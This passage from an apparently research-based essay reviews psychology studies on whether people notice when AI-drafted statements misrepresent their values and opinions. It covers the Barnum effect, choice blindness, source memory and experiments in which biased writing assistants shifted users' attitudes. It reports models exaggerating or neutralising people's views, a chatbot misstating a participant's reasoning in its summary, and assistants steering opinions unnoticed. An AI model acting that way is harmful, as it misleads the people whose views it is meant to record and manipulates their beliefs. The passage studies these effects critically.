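### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment in which 39 of his students took a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same personality sketch, presented as their individual results, and they rated how well it described them. The average rating was about 4.3 out of 5. Forer had put the sketch together mostly from an astrology book. It said, for example, that the reader tends to be self-critical and is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

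Psychologists call people's tendency to accept general, often flattering descriptions as specifically about them the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. The effect doesn't require laziness or politeness. Forer's students may have read the sketch with great interest and checked it against their own lives. They would have found that most of it was true of them, but they were wrong to think it came from their test results.

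A values card is somewhat protected against this because its list of things to attend to makes it more concrete than Forer's sketch, and because it follows an interview in which the person has talked about their own choices. But a line can be concrete without distinguishing one person from another. For example, "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, and it's hard to think of a parent who would object to that.

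Another card from the same study, "Inspiring Discipline", lists role models who embody discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. The father, who began with a rule about the computer, might well have approved that one too. Both cards may be true of him, but if he would approve either, his approval doesn't explain why only one went into the moral graph under his name. That depended on which card the model showed him.

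Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards from interviews about the question they had picked and from interviews about the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to their own question. Participants picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. But the result would be the same if the cards sounded so agreeable that it hardly mattered which question they came from.

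Two details favour the first reading. Participants passed over more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't approving everything that sounded nice. Software had also selected cards that resembled the participant's own, so the cards from other questions were probably relevant.

### Four portraits of the same person

Yun and colleagues' study gives more direct evidence of how selective people are, because it showed them both portraits that were supposed to fit them and portraits that didn't. The 20 participants, mostly in their early twenties, chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day had instructions to behave like a curious friend, with no mention of values. On average, people sent it 159 messages and chatted for 3.3 hours, though the study required only 40 minutes. They also filled in the 57-item values questionnaire.

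In the interview afterwards, each participant read answers to five questions. One was about wealth and the responsibilities of the wealthy, and one was about whether a thriving society depends more on strong community bonds or on individual freedom. The participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a potential friend, such as "What does love mean to you?"

For each question they saw four answers without labels, all written by a model in the first person:

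- The *matched* answer drew on the participant's chats with Day.
- The *survey-based* answer drew on their questionnaire scores.
- The *random* answer expressed values that the software had set at random.
- The *opposite* answer expressed what the model took to be the reverse of their views.

Participants rated every answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Yun and colleagues converted the average ratings to percentages by subtracting 1 and dividing by 5.

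| Answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Survey-based | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Opposite | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

These are not percentages of people who agreed. On this scale, a rating of 3, "a little like me", comes out as 40%.

The gap between 77% and 35% is good news for anyone who relies on approvals, because people did not accept just any portrait a model wrote in their name. They were best at spotting the opposite on questions they had written themselves. One person said the content gave it away because she would never say such things.

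Style may also have helped. The ratings reflected both the content and the style of an answer. In one published example, the opposite answer opens in stiff, formal prose while the other three are chatty, so a participant could reject it without thinking about values. MGE's cards all share one format, so its participants don't get this kind of clue.

The random answers are more worrying. People rated them 51% overall, above "a little like me", although nothing in them came from the person. Participants said they gave middling marks because an answer was "nice", or general enough to cover any kind of value. This looks like the Barnum effect, but the study isn't a clean test of it. Forer gave everybody the same sketch, made of lines that suit almost anyone, whereas a random set of values will match some people fairly well by luck. With 20 participants, Yun and colleagues can't separate the Barnum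 effect from lucky matches, and a middling mark isn't an approval. Still, MGE participants have to say yes or no to whether a card is accurate, even if they think it is "a bit like me, and nicely put".

The participants could also compare four answers side by side, which MGE doesn't let people do. A bland answer looks weaker next to one that mentions your fear of heights. Forer's students saw only one sketch, and someone reviewing a values card likewise sees only one draft.

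### Doubting one's own answer

Later in the interview, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One came from their own questionnaire answers and the other from the model's attempt to answer the questionnaire for them. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so people probably did recognise themselves, though the sample is too small to tell how reliably.

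The five who preferred the model's chart weren't necessarily fooled, because a person's own answers are not a perfect standard either. One realised she had misread some of the questions. Another blamed a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale and thought she might give stronger opinions if she took the questionnaire again. A third said the model did best on the items where he had wanted to answer "it depends".

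The participants could then read the model's reasons for each of its answers, and one man began to doubt himself. He had given 5 out of 6 to an item about whether it is important that one's country is secure and stable. The model had predicted 2, on the grounds that he didn't really think about this. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

The model had no positive evidence for its prediction. The subject had never come up in the chats, and this man had sent Day only 70 messages, fewer than anyone else. Yun and colleagues describe his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. They seem right that the explanation persuaded him on little evidence. But he may also have noticed something true. If a value is what a person attends to, as in MGE, then never thinking about national security is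 a reason to leave it off the list. He believed the chats sometimes showed what he really wanted better than his questionnaire did.

He was also among the most accepting participants. On one question, he rated both the matched answer and the opposite answer 6 out of 6, and explained that they didn't contradict each other.

Other participants kept their own views. The model inferred that one man cared little about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, and he called the reasoning "super forced". A woman whom the model rated 6 on avoiding shame kept her own rating of 3 and said that she doesn't care much what others think of her. Whether participants could check the model's reason seems to have mattered. People can see that mentioning a cheap kebab doesn't show how much someone cares about wealth, but it is harder for them to dispute the observation that they never mention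 a topic.

All the explanations used "I", as though the participant were speaking, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people more accepting. The researchers also recruited participants through personal and professional networks, then interviewed each one at length about a tool they had built themselves. Some of the 13 participants who said they were convinced by the end that AI can understand human values may have been being polite to an acquaintance. Politeness is less likely to have affected the blind ratings, because participants didn't know which answer would please the researchers.

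### The work of objecting

Approving a card takes one word, but to change it the father has to find what is wrong, explain it to the chatbot, read a new version and decide again. He also has to describe his value in terms of what he pays attention to, which most people can't do without help. So the people who most need the model to write the card are also the least able to correct it.

Payment may also encourage people to agree. Study participants on Prolific usually get a fixed sum, so each extra round of editing lowers what they earn per hour. A finished card is also the status quo, which satisficing respondents tend to leave alone. The system that Fulay and colleagues built for political views made leaving the draft alone even easier, because the model's estimate stood if the person did nothing.

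Missing items are probably the hardest to fix. When the father reads a card, he checks the lines in front of him, and nothing on the screen reminds him of what he said ten minutes ago about wanting his son to keep promises. In Yun and colleagues' study, one participant felt torn between the two charts because only one gave weight to loyalty and reliability. If this person had seen only the other chart, they might never have noticed what was missing.

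How much this matters in practice is unknown. Klingefjord and colleagues let participants edit a card until they were satisfied, but do not report how many made changes or what they changed. A low number would be ambiguous anyway, since people also leave a card alone when it is right. It would be more useful to know whether people edit more when editing is easy, for example when they can strike out a line with one click.

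### Cards drafted from someone else's interview

These causes could act together in MGE's substitution step. If a participant's new card matches one already in the pool, the participant sees the existing card instead. The pool starts empty, and a new card is added only if it matches none already there.

The test for a match is strict as written. The two cards must direct attention to exactly the same things and be about equally detailed, and the people whose values they describe must be likely to regard any remaining difference as an oversight. The model must also judge that a person who expressed one value would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about.

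After the process, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about these merged values. They report that 95% felt the merged value represented them well, and they believe they could raise this to 99%.

The substitution affected most of the sample. About 485 of the 500 participants got as far as a card, and the final graph had 85 values. If each person contributed one card, around 400, more than four in five, ended up with a card that the model had drafted from another person's interview.

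One explanation for the 95% is that these people really do share values. This is plausible, because everyone was answering one of only three questions. Of 60 conversations in which someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion, 22% led to the same card, "Informed Autonomy". Women with similar experiences probably have some values in common. If so, the model was good at recognising the same value in different words, and the participants confirmed it.

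The other reading is that agreement is easy. The participants never saw the card that the model had written from their own interview, so they couldn't notice what the replacement lacked. They had just discussed a topic and were then shown a well-written card about it. A satisficing participant would accept the card, as would a polite one, and a careful one might find it true, as Forer's students did with their sketch. The last condition for a match makes this worse because it requires the model to look for cards that the person would endorse. A high rate of endorsement then shows that the model can predict what people will endorse, but not that it has found what they meant.

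In the case study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and those who had opened with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else. These results could mean that the interview works equally well for everyone, or that people answer favorably after a friendly process.

The comparison groups are some evidence that agreeableness alone doesn't explain why people endorsed their drafts. Klingefjord and colleagues asked similar follow-up questions of people who had voted on short comments instead, and MGE scored higher on all the relevant ones. A general habit of agreeing would have raised scores in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. But the questions were about the whole process, and a pleasant conversation with an attentive chatbot could raise scores even if the cards were no better.

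To interpret the 95%, we would need to know how many participants would have accepted a card that the model had judged *not* to match theirs. The 95% is strong evidence of shared values if only half would have accepted such a card, but hardly any evidence if 90% would have. The random answers in Yun and colleagues' study suggest that the rate would be well above zero, but they don't show how far above. The rate matters a good deal for the graph, because the first participant to express a value also determined the wording of the card for everyone the software later matched to it.

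## Do people notice when words attributed to them are not theirs?

Asking the father to approve his card protects him only if he would notice a mistake in it. Since 2005, psychologists have tested how well people notice such mistakes by secretly changing someone's answer and handing it back as their own. Many people don't notice the change, an effect called choice blindness, and some give reasons for an answer they never gave.

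In the first experiment, people chose the more attractive of two female faces, then received the photo and explained their choice. In three of 15 rounds, a card trick left them holding the other photo. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened. Some praised features that only the face they had not chosen had.

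Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. They ought to guard their moral opinions more closely.

### Arguing for the opposite view

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a two-page survey on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with general moral principles, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). The rest used the same scale for issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

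Some statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper, lightly glued over a second set with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of it. When they folded the page back, their ratings were still in place, but "forbidden" now read "permitted". The researcher then asked them to read three statements aloud, two of which had changed, and explain their ratings.

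Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at the time. When the researcher later revealed the reversals, participants said they had sensed something wrong with a further 11% of the principles and 1% of the issues. In all, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters then read what people had said in defence of their ratings, without knowing which statements had been reversed. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

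These opinions were fairly strong, since the reversals people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Hall and colleagues argue against concluding that people had no real opinion if they defended the opposite one a few minutes later, because that would mean half of Swedes had no opinion on the most debated moral issues of the day. People may instead have defended the reversed opinion because they trusted the form. The wording on a paper form doesn't normally change, so someone who sees their own mark next to a statement has good reason to think they agreed with it. They may then look for the reasons they must have had, and they can usually find some on a difficult moral question.

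### How long a swapped opinion lasts

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people at Lund University, on whether such changes last. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, after the software had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Some participants only had to read out their position, while others also had to explain it. Every answer had a "change" button, which the experimenter pointed out to anyone who hesitated.

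In both experiments, people left about half of the altered answers uncorrected. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. In the first experiment, 73% of the uncorrected answers had switched to the other side of the scale after a few minutes, and 41% had after a week. In the second, the figures were 67% and 47%. Only 11% to 17% of the answers the software had not altered switched sides.

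Those figures overstate the effect, because people who let a change stand had been less sure of their opinion to begin with. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, and the unaltered answers, because the software selected answers to alter at random. By that comparison, the alteration moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes. A week later, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

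Strandberg and colleagues also report that accepted answers moved about ten points further when people had explained them. If explaining caused the difference, it would be a problem for values interviews, which constantly ask people to explain themselves. But people who had to explain also corrected somewhat more of their altered answers, so those who still missed a change may have been especially unsure. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

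People also often missed the change in other experiments, but the effect on their preferences varied. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered survey answers during a Swedish election campaign. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. A large Argentine replication, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, used faces and found a shift in preference that had disappeared a week later.

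*Self-delivered misinformation* connects this work to Loftus's. In its experiment, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the researchers then altered some of the answers. Most participants who did not notice an alteration later shifted their account of the film towards it. Loftus put false details into her questions, whereas these witnesses found them in what looked like their own testimony.

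### What makes people notice

People are more likely to notice an altered answer when they hold a firm view on that question. In the two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, average confidence was 70 and 77 out of 100 for the altered answers that people corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they let stand. But even when people in the park survey had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals.

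Thinking of oneself as a person with firm views helps much less. Participants in the park who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Those who were politically active did notice more of the reversed news issues, but political involvement made no difference in the later tablet experiment. Scores on a short test of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong were a better predictor in that experiment, which suggests that people who double-check their first thought also double-check the record. Party doesn't seem to matter either. *Depolarizing American voters* found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their own answers.

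Few people have a firm prior view on which feelings they attend to. This may be why the woman in the MGE interview about abortion objected to what the card implied about other religions but not to its line about loyalty and blessing.

Some people notice and say nothing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies in 20 pairs and to justify some of their choices. In four of the pairs, the page asking for a justification showed the reply they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 9% of the swaps, but nine people who never objected could describe the trick afterwards. In the Argentine study, people also reported lower confidence in altered answers they had not challenged.

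People probably notice when a value statement isn't theirs more often than Wu's 9% suggests. The replies in that study were about other people's questions and often differed little in quality, so participants had little reason to remember which one they had picked. But doubts that people don't voice still matter when they approve a statement, because the record shows only that they approved it.

### Whose idea was it?

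People can lose track of what they contributed to a text even when nobody tricks them. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then for a sentence about each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, participants saw the sentences again and said where each idea and its wording had come from.

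| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so 38% accuracy means that people usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own if they had put it into words themselves. They weren't aware of these mistakes. When either the person or the chatbot had come up with the idea and the other had written it, people's confidence about the source of the idea averaged around 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

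Zindulka and colleagues explain this with a standard theory of memory. People usually infer where a thought came from, because they rarely store its source. They rely on traces such as the effort of thinking something up or the look of the page where they read it. Writing a sentence about a borrowed idea leaves traces of effort similar to those left by coming up with it. Fluent text adds to the confusion because people tend to take ease of reading as a sign that the words are their own.

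In a values interview, an idea and its wording can come from different sources. The model may write a card from what the father said, which puts his idea in the model's words. If the chatbot asks about curiosity and he answers with a story about his son's drawings, he may be putting the chatbot's idea in his own words. People are worst at remembering the source in this second case. The father has some advantages over Zindulka's participants, who had to keep track of 40 ideas about topics such as plastic waste and phishing e-mails, because he sees only one card and it concerns his own child.

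People can also remember that a model wrote something without saying so. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 people, in which participants did not feel that they owned or had authored AI-generated text, yet refrained from naming the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence on the text. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people took more of a model's suggestions when it imitated their style, and also felt more strongly that the result was theirs. So if the father says "that's my card", he may mean that he recognises his value in it, or only that it sounds like him and he had some influence on it.

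### What changes when a model only tidies up

A model asked only to write up what a person said may add little of its own, depending on what counts as a change.

Most individual claims survive when a model rewrites a text. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a model rewrote academic peer reviews and then matched the claims in the old and new versions. It could match 94.7% of the original claims after polishing a review and 86.2% after rewriting it from an outline. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models polished scientific claims, and human annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. Even careful readers, then, can't easily tell when a model has changed the meaning.

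Strength and tone are less stable. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant test, because it included an approval step much like MGE's. The researchers asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For each one, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model received either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph and wrote its own paragraph, which participants then had to edit until it reflected their opinion.

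Participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and mostly made small changes. In 63% of cases, they preferred the model's paragraph to their own for explaining their opinion to someone. In about half of those cases, one of their reasons was that it reflected their opinion better.

Over 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the model's paragraphs made the people they were attributed to seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and also more optimistic and less angry. The changes were about twice as large when the model worked from a rating or a list of reasons as when it revised a full paragraph. A card written from an interview falls between these cases, because the model has plenty of the person's words but must condense them into a new format.

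The writers disliked the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that AI tends to do this, those people edited the model's text no more than the earlier writers had and liked it just as much. They may have thought the clearer writing was worth some exaggeration, or they may not have noticed the exaggeration in the text they were given, despite the warning.

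Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measure them against the person's own paragraph, which could be a poor guide to what the person thinks. The model added about 18 points of apparent confidence for writers who had sounded unsure, and under 3 for those who had sounded confident. Some of the writers who sounded unsure may have been sure of their opinion but bad at writing about it, in which case the model corrected the impression they gave. It misstated the views of those who really were unsure, and a reader can't tell from the text which of these happened.

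Telling a model to preserve the meaning doesn't prevent this. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to keep the voice and meaning of posts on 13 contested topics, then used software to score the opinions before and after. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic in one set except atheism, where it moved them the other way. The main analysis left out posts that ended up on the opposite side, so it describes changes in how strongly a post expressed its opinion, which an author could easily overlook. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may do better, but they mostly leaned in the same directions. This is an example of model lean, the direction in which a model's drafts tend to differ from what people would have written unaided.

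Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that a model can also make people sound more neutral. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who had the chatbot write much of the text than among people without one. These heavy users had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have had weaker opinions from the start. They felt that the essay was less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with it as the others were. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group.

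The heavy users' neutral essays may be compatible with the extreme paragraphs from Röttger's models, because those models always received a position, whereas the heavy users may often have passed on only the question. A model probably hedges when it isn't given someone's view and overstates that view when it is. A values interview may reveal only part of the person's view, leaving the model to fill in the rest, so both errors could appear on one card.

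Rewriting also makes personal material less personal. When Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise student essays from 2021, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models that rewrote people's stories about their own lives used fewer first-person words and replaced explicit reasoning with abstract interpretation. The card in the abortion interview likewise left out the woman's memory of being scared.

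### A draft is not a secret swap

Errors in a values card should be easier to notice than those in a choice blindness experiment. Participants know that a model wrote the card, so they have no reason to trust it as a record of what they said, and the chatbot asks what they would change. Both were also true in Röttger's study, where people still left 77% of the paragraphs unedited, but nobody knows how many of those needed editing. In Strandberg's experiments, every altered answer was wrong, and people caught about half of them even though they had much less reason to be suspicious.

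Other features make errors harder for the participant to notice. A card is well written, and people correct good writing less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who didn't know where a text came from made far fewer edits to AI-written abstracts, mainly because of how the text read. The card also contains details that the participant remembers giving. If the father finds his son's drawings in the first line, he has a reason to trust the next line, which he never said. The errors are also likely to be smaller than a reversal. An extra item about eyes lighting up doesn't contradict what the person thinks, as "permitted" in place of "forbidden" does.

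The chatbot's summaries during the interview are closer to choice blindness than the card is. In the abortion interview, for instance, the chatbot said the woman had weighed outcomes just after she admitted that she hadn't, and it built its next question on that summary. Strandberg's experimenters similarly showed people an altered answer and asked for the reasons behind it. Unlike the experimenters, the chatbot altered the answer by accident. The woman had also only just given her real answer, yet she didn't correct the summary.

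People won't reliably remember afterwards whether an idea was theirs or the chatbot's. Suppose the chatbot raised curiosity and the father supplied the examples. Zindulka's results suggest that, if asked a week later whose idea it was, he could well sincerely claim it as his own. The transcript would be better evidence of who mentioned it first, though it can't show whether he already cared about it.

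## Does writing with an opinionated model change what people think?

If the father tells a friend next week that curiosity was his own idea, he may just be wrong about where it came from. But he may also have come to care more about curiosity because he spent fifteen minutes putting it into words with a chatbot. Researchers have studied this possibility mainly through co-writing, in which a person writes while a model suggests words they can accept, change or ignore. They make the model favour one side of an issue, let people write with it, and then ask the writers for their own opinion. An attitude shift is a change in that opinion, compared with a control group or the person's own earlier answer.

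### An assistant with a view on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They showed 1,506 Americans a page that looked like a Reddit discussion and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote without help. The others had an assistant that worked like e-mail autocomplete. When they paused, grey text appeared after their last word, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key.

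The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For half of the assisted writers, Jakesch and colleagues gave the model hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society. For the other half, they instructed it to explain why social media is bad for society. One instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the model's suggestions shifted to match participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a reminder just before the participant's latest sentence. In the experiment, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its completions of sentences that participants had begun.

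Other people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants who wrote without help argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. With an assistant, the odds that a sentence argued the model's side were about twice as high, whether the model favored or opposed social media.

The writers may have accepted words they didn't believe, so the more important result comes from a survey they took after the writing task, with no suggestions on the screen. In that survey, 45% of the writers whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted writers. The effect size *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, was 0.22 for the assistant that praised social media and 0.19 for the one that criticised it. These effects are small. A *d* of 0.2 would move someone from the middle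 of a group to about its 58th percentile.

### Were they just in a hurry?

Paid participants might accept suggestions to finish sooner, so Jakesch and colleagues first looked at how much text people had taken from the model. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and about 25% together with the model, and they accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of their post.

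They then compared fast and slow writers, on the assumption that people who accept text for convenience spend little time on it. They scored each post from −1 (all its sentences say social media is bad) to 1 (all say it is good). On average, the posts of assisted writers were 0.29 closer to the model's side than those of the control group. The gap was 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Hurry therefore seems to explain part of the effect on the posts, but the effect remained among the slower writers, even though four minutes is plenty of time for five sentences.

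Participants chose their own pace, which weakens this comparison. Those who wrote slowly may have had firmer opinions or liked the assistant less. The comparison also covers only the posts. The survey is better evidence against convenience as an explanation, since agreeing with the model there saved no time.

A demand effect also seems unlikely. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main question straight after the writing task, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Few noticed that the assistant took a side. The share who said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable was 10% when it agreed with them and 30% when it contradicted them.

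Jakesch and colleagues deliberately did not measure participants' opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed before the discussion. These answers also leaned towards the model's side, by 14% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). Because assignment to the assistants was random, the groups should have started with about the same opinions, so it seems that some people misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one. For the same reason, asking the father after the interview could not establish whether he has always valued curiosity.

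### Opinions recorded weeks earlier

Four of the same researchers joined two others for a larger test, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

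In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Another group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion of testing from 1 to 5, with questions on unrelated topics mixed in to hide the study's purpose. People who had used the assistant rated testing nearly half a point more favourably than people who had written alone. Reading the list had a smaller effect.

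An average shift of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved one step on the scale and the rest did not move. Answers on such scales typically have a standard deviation of a little over one point. If that was true here, the shift corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4, twice what Jakesch and colleagues found.

The group with the list matters because an assistant also gives people information, and someone who learns a good argument for testing has a legitimate reason to think better of it. If information explained the whole effect, the list should have worked as well as the assistant. But the comparison is imperfect because people read the list before they started, whereas the assistant's arguments kept appearing while they were deciding what to write. The assistant could have had more influence because people used its arguments in their own essays, or just because they paid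 more attention to them.

About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. In the earlier social media experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them, so the group that accepted nothing probably included a disproportionate number of people who disliked testing. That should have put the group further from the model's side than the control group, but it was closer, so reading the suggestions evidently influenced people even when they rejected them.

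The second experiment filled the main gap in the earlier research by recording its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote anything. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking, while GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the model suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants with an assistant moved from their earlier opinion towards the position it suggested, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

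Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Many Americans made up their minds about the death penalty long ago, so the influence isn't limited to questions people have hardly considered.

### Warnings that didn't help

About three quarters of the assisted writers called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who told Dolan that similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

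Röttger and colleagues warned participants about exaggeration in AI-written paragraphs. These warnings also failed, even though participants had to dismiss them before editing and again before choosing a version.

Warnings seem to work better when the model argues openly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people discussed a misconception they held with a chatbot that tried to correct it. Without a warning, their belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people warned that the chatbot was politically biased, it fell by 0.86 points after a stronger warning and 0.93 after a milder one. The warnings reduced the chatbot's influence by between a fifth and a third.

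A warning about the chatbot's bias can help in a debate because people know which arguments come from the chatbot and can discount them. It doesn't help in an essay because writers judge each suggestion by whether it seems true, and knowing that the assistant leans to one side gives them no reason to reject a sentence they agree with.

### What writers do when a suggestion appears

Interviews with people who had used such an assistant support this explanation. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. Straight afterwards, they played back a recording of each session, paused it whenever something happened, and asked the writer what they had been thinking. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

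Most of the writers Bhat and colleagues studied started with their own memories, such as friends one had made during the pandemic, or another's wife, who had lost friends over politics. When they paused to work out the next sentence, the assistant offered one within about two seconds. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading", one writer said. The researchers describe people as no longer asking what they think about the topic, but whether they agree with the suggestion.

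In the recorded sessions, assisted writers took an average of 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. They had suggestions on the screen for nearly two minutes of a session that lasted about four, and they probably spent much of that time reading and judging them.

Writers could accept a suggestion without strongly agreeing with it. One had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". These true sentences added up to a critical essay, even though the writer hadn't come to believe anything new about harassment. A father's values card could go wrong in the same way if every line on it is true of him but he would have named other things himself.

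After accepting a sentence, people often made it personal by replacing a stiff word or adding an example from their own lives, but they usually kept the main idea. One writer accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt a need to explain why they had "said" it and wrote about their own experience. The father does something similar when he adds a true story about his son to the chatbot's summary about nurturing creativity, which makes the summary sound more like him.

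Three of the 19 writers mostly found the assistant a nuisance. One of them typed as fast as possible so that no suggestion could appear. Another disagreed with the assistant's praise of social media and argued against it. Arguing against a point still means writing about it, so the assistant could influence what an essay discussed without changing the writer's opinion.

Bhat and colleagues sorted the text of the 1,291 sessions into 20 topics, such as addiction and loneliness. People who had seen a suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it as people who had not. When the count included only words they had typed themselves, their odds were still 1.65 times as high. This might explain why people who accept no suggestions can still shift their opinion.

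However, these figures probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continued what the person had just written. Someone already writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. But this comparison includes the text they accepted from the model, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed what people wrote in their own words.

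Nearly all the writers felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One said they hadn't been influenced because they had chosen not to use some of the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues point out that people could accept or reject each idea they saw but couldn't choose which ideas they were shown. For the same reason, it is hard for people to object to what a values card leaves out.

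### Why would writing change an opinion?

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible mechanisms, all from older psychology, and her experiments were not designed to decide between them.

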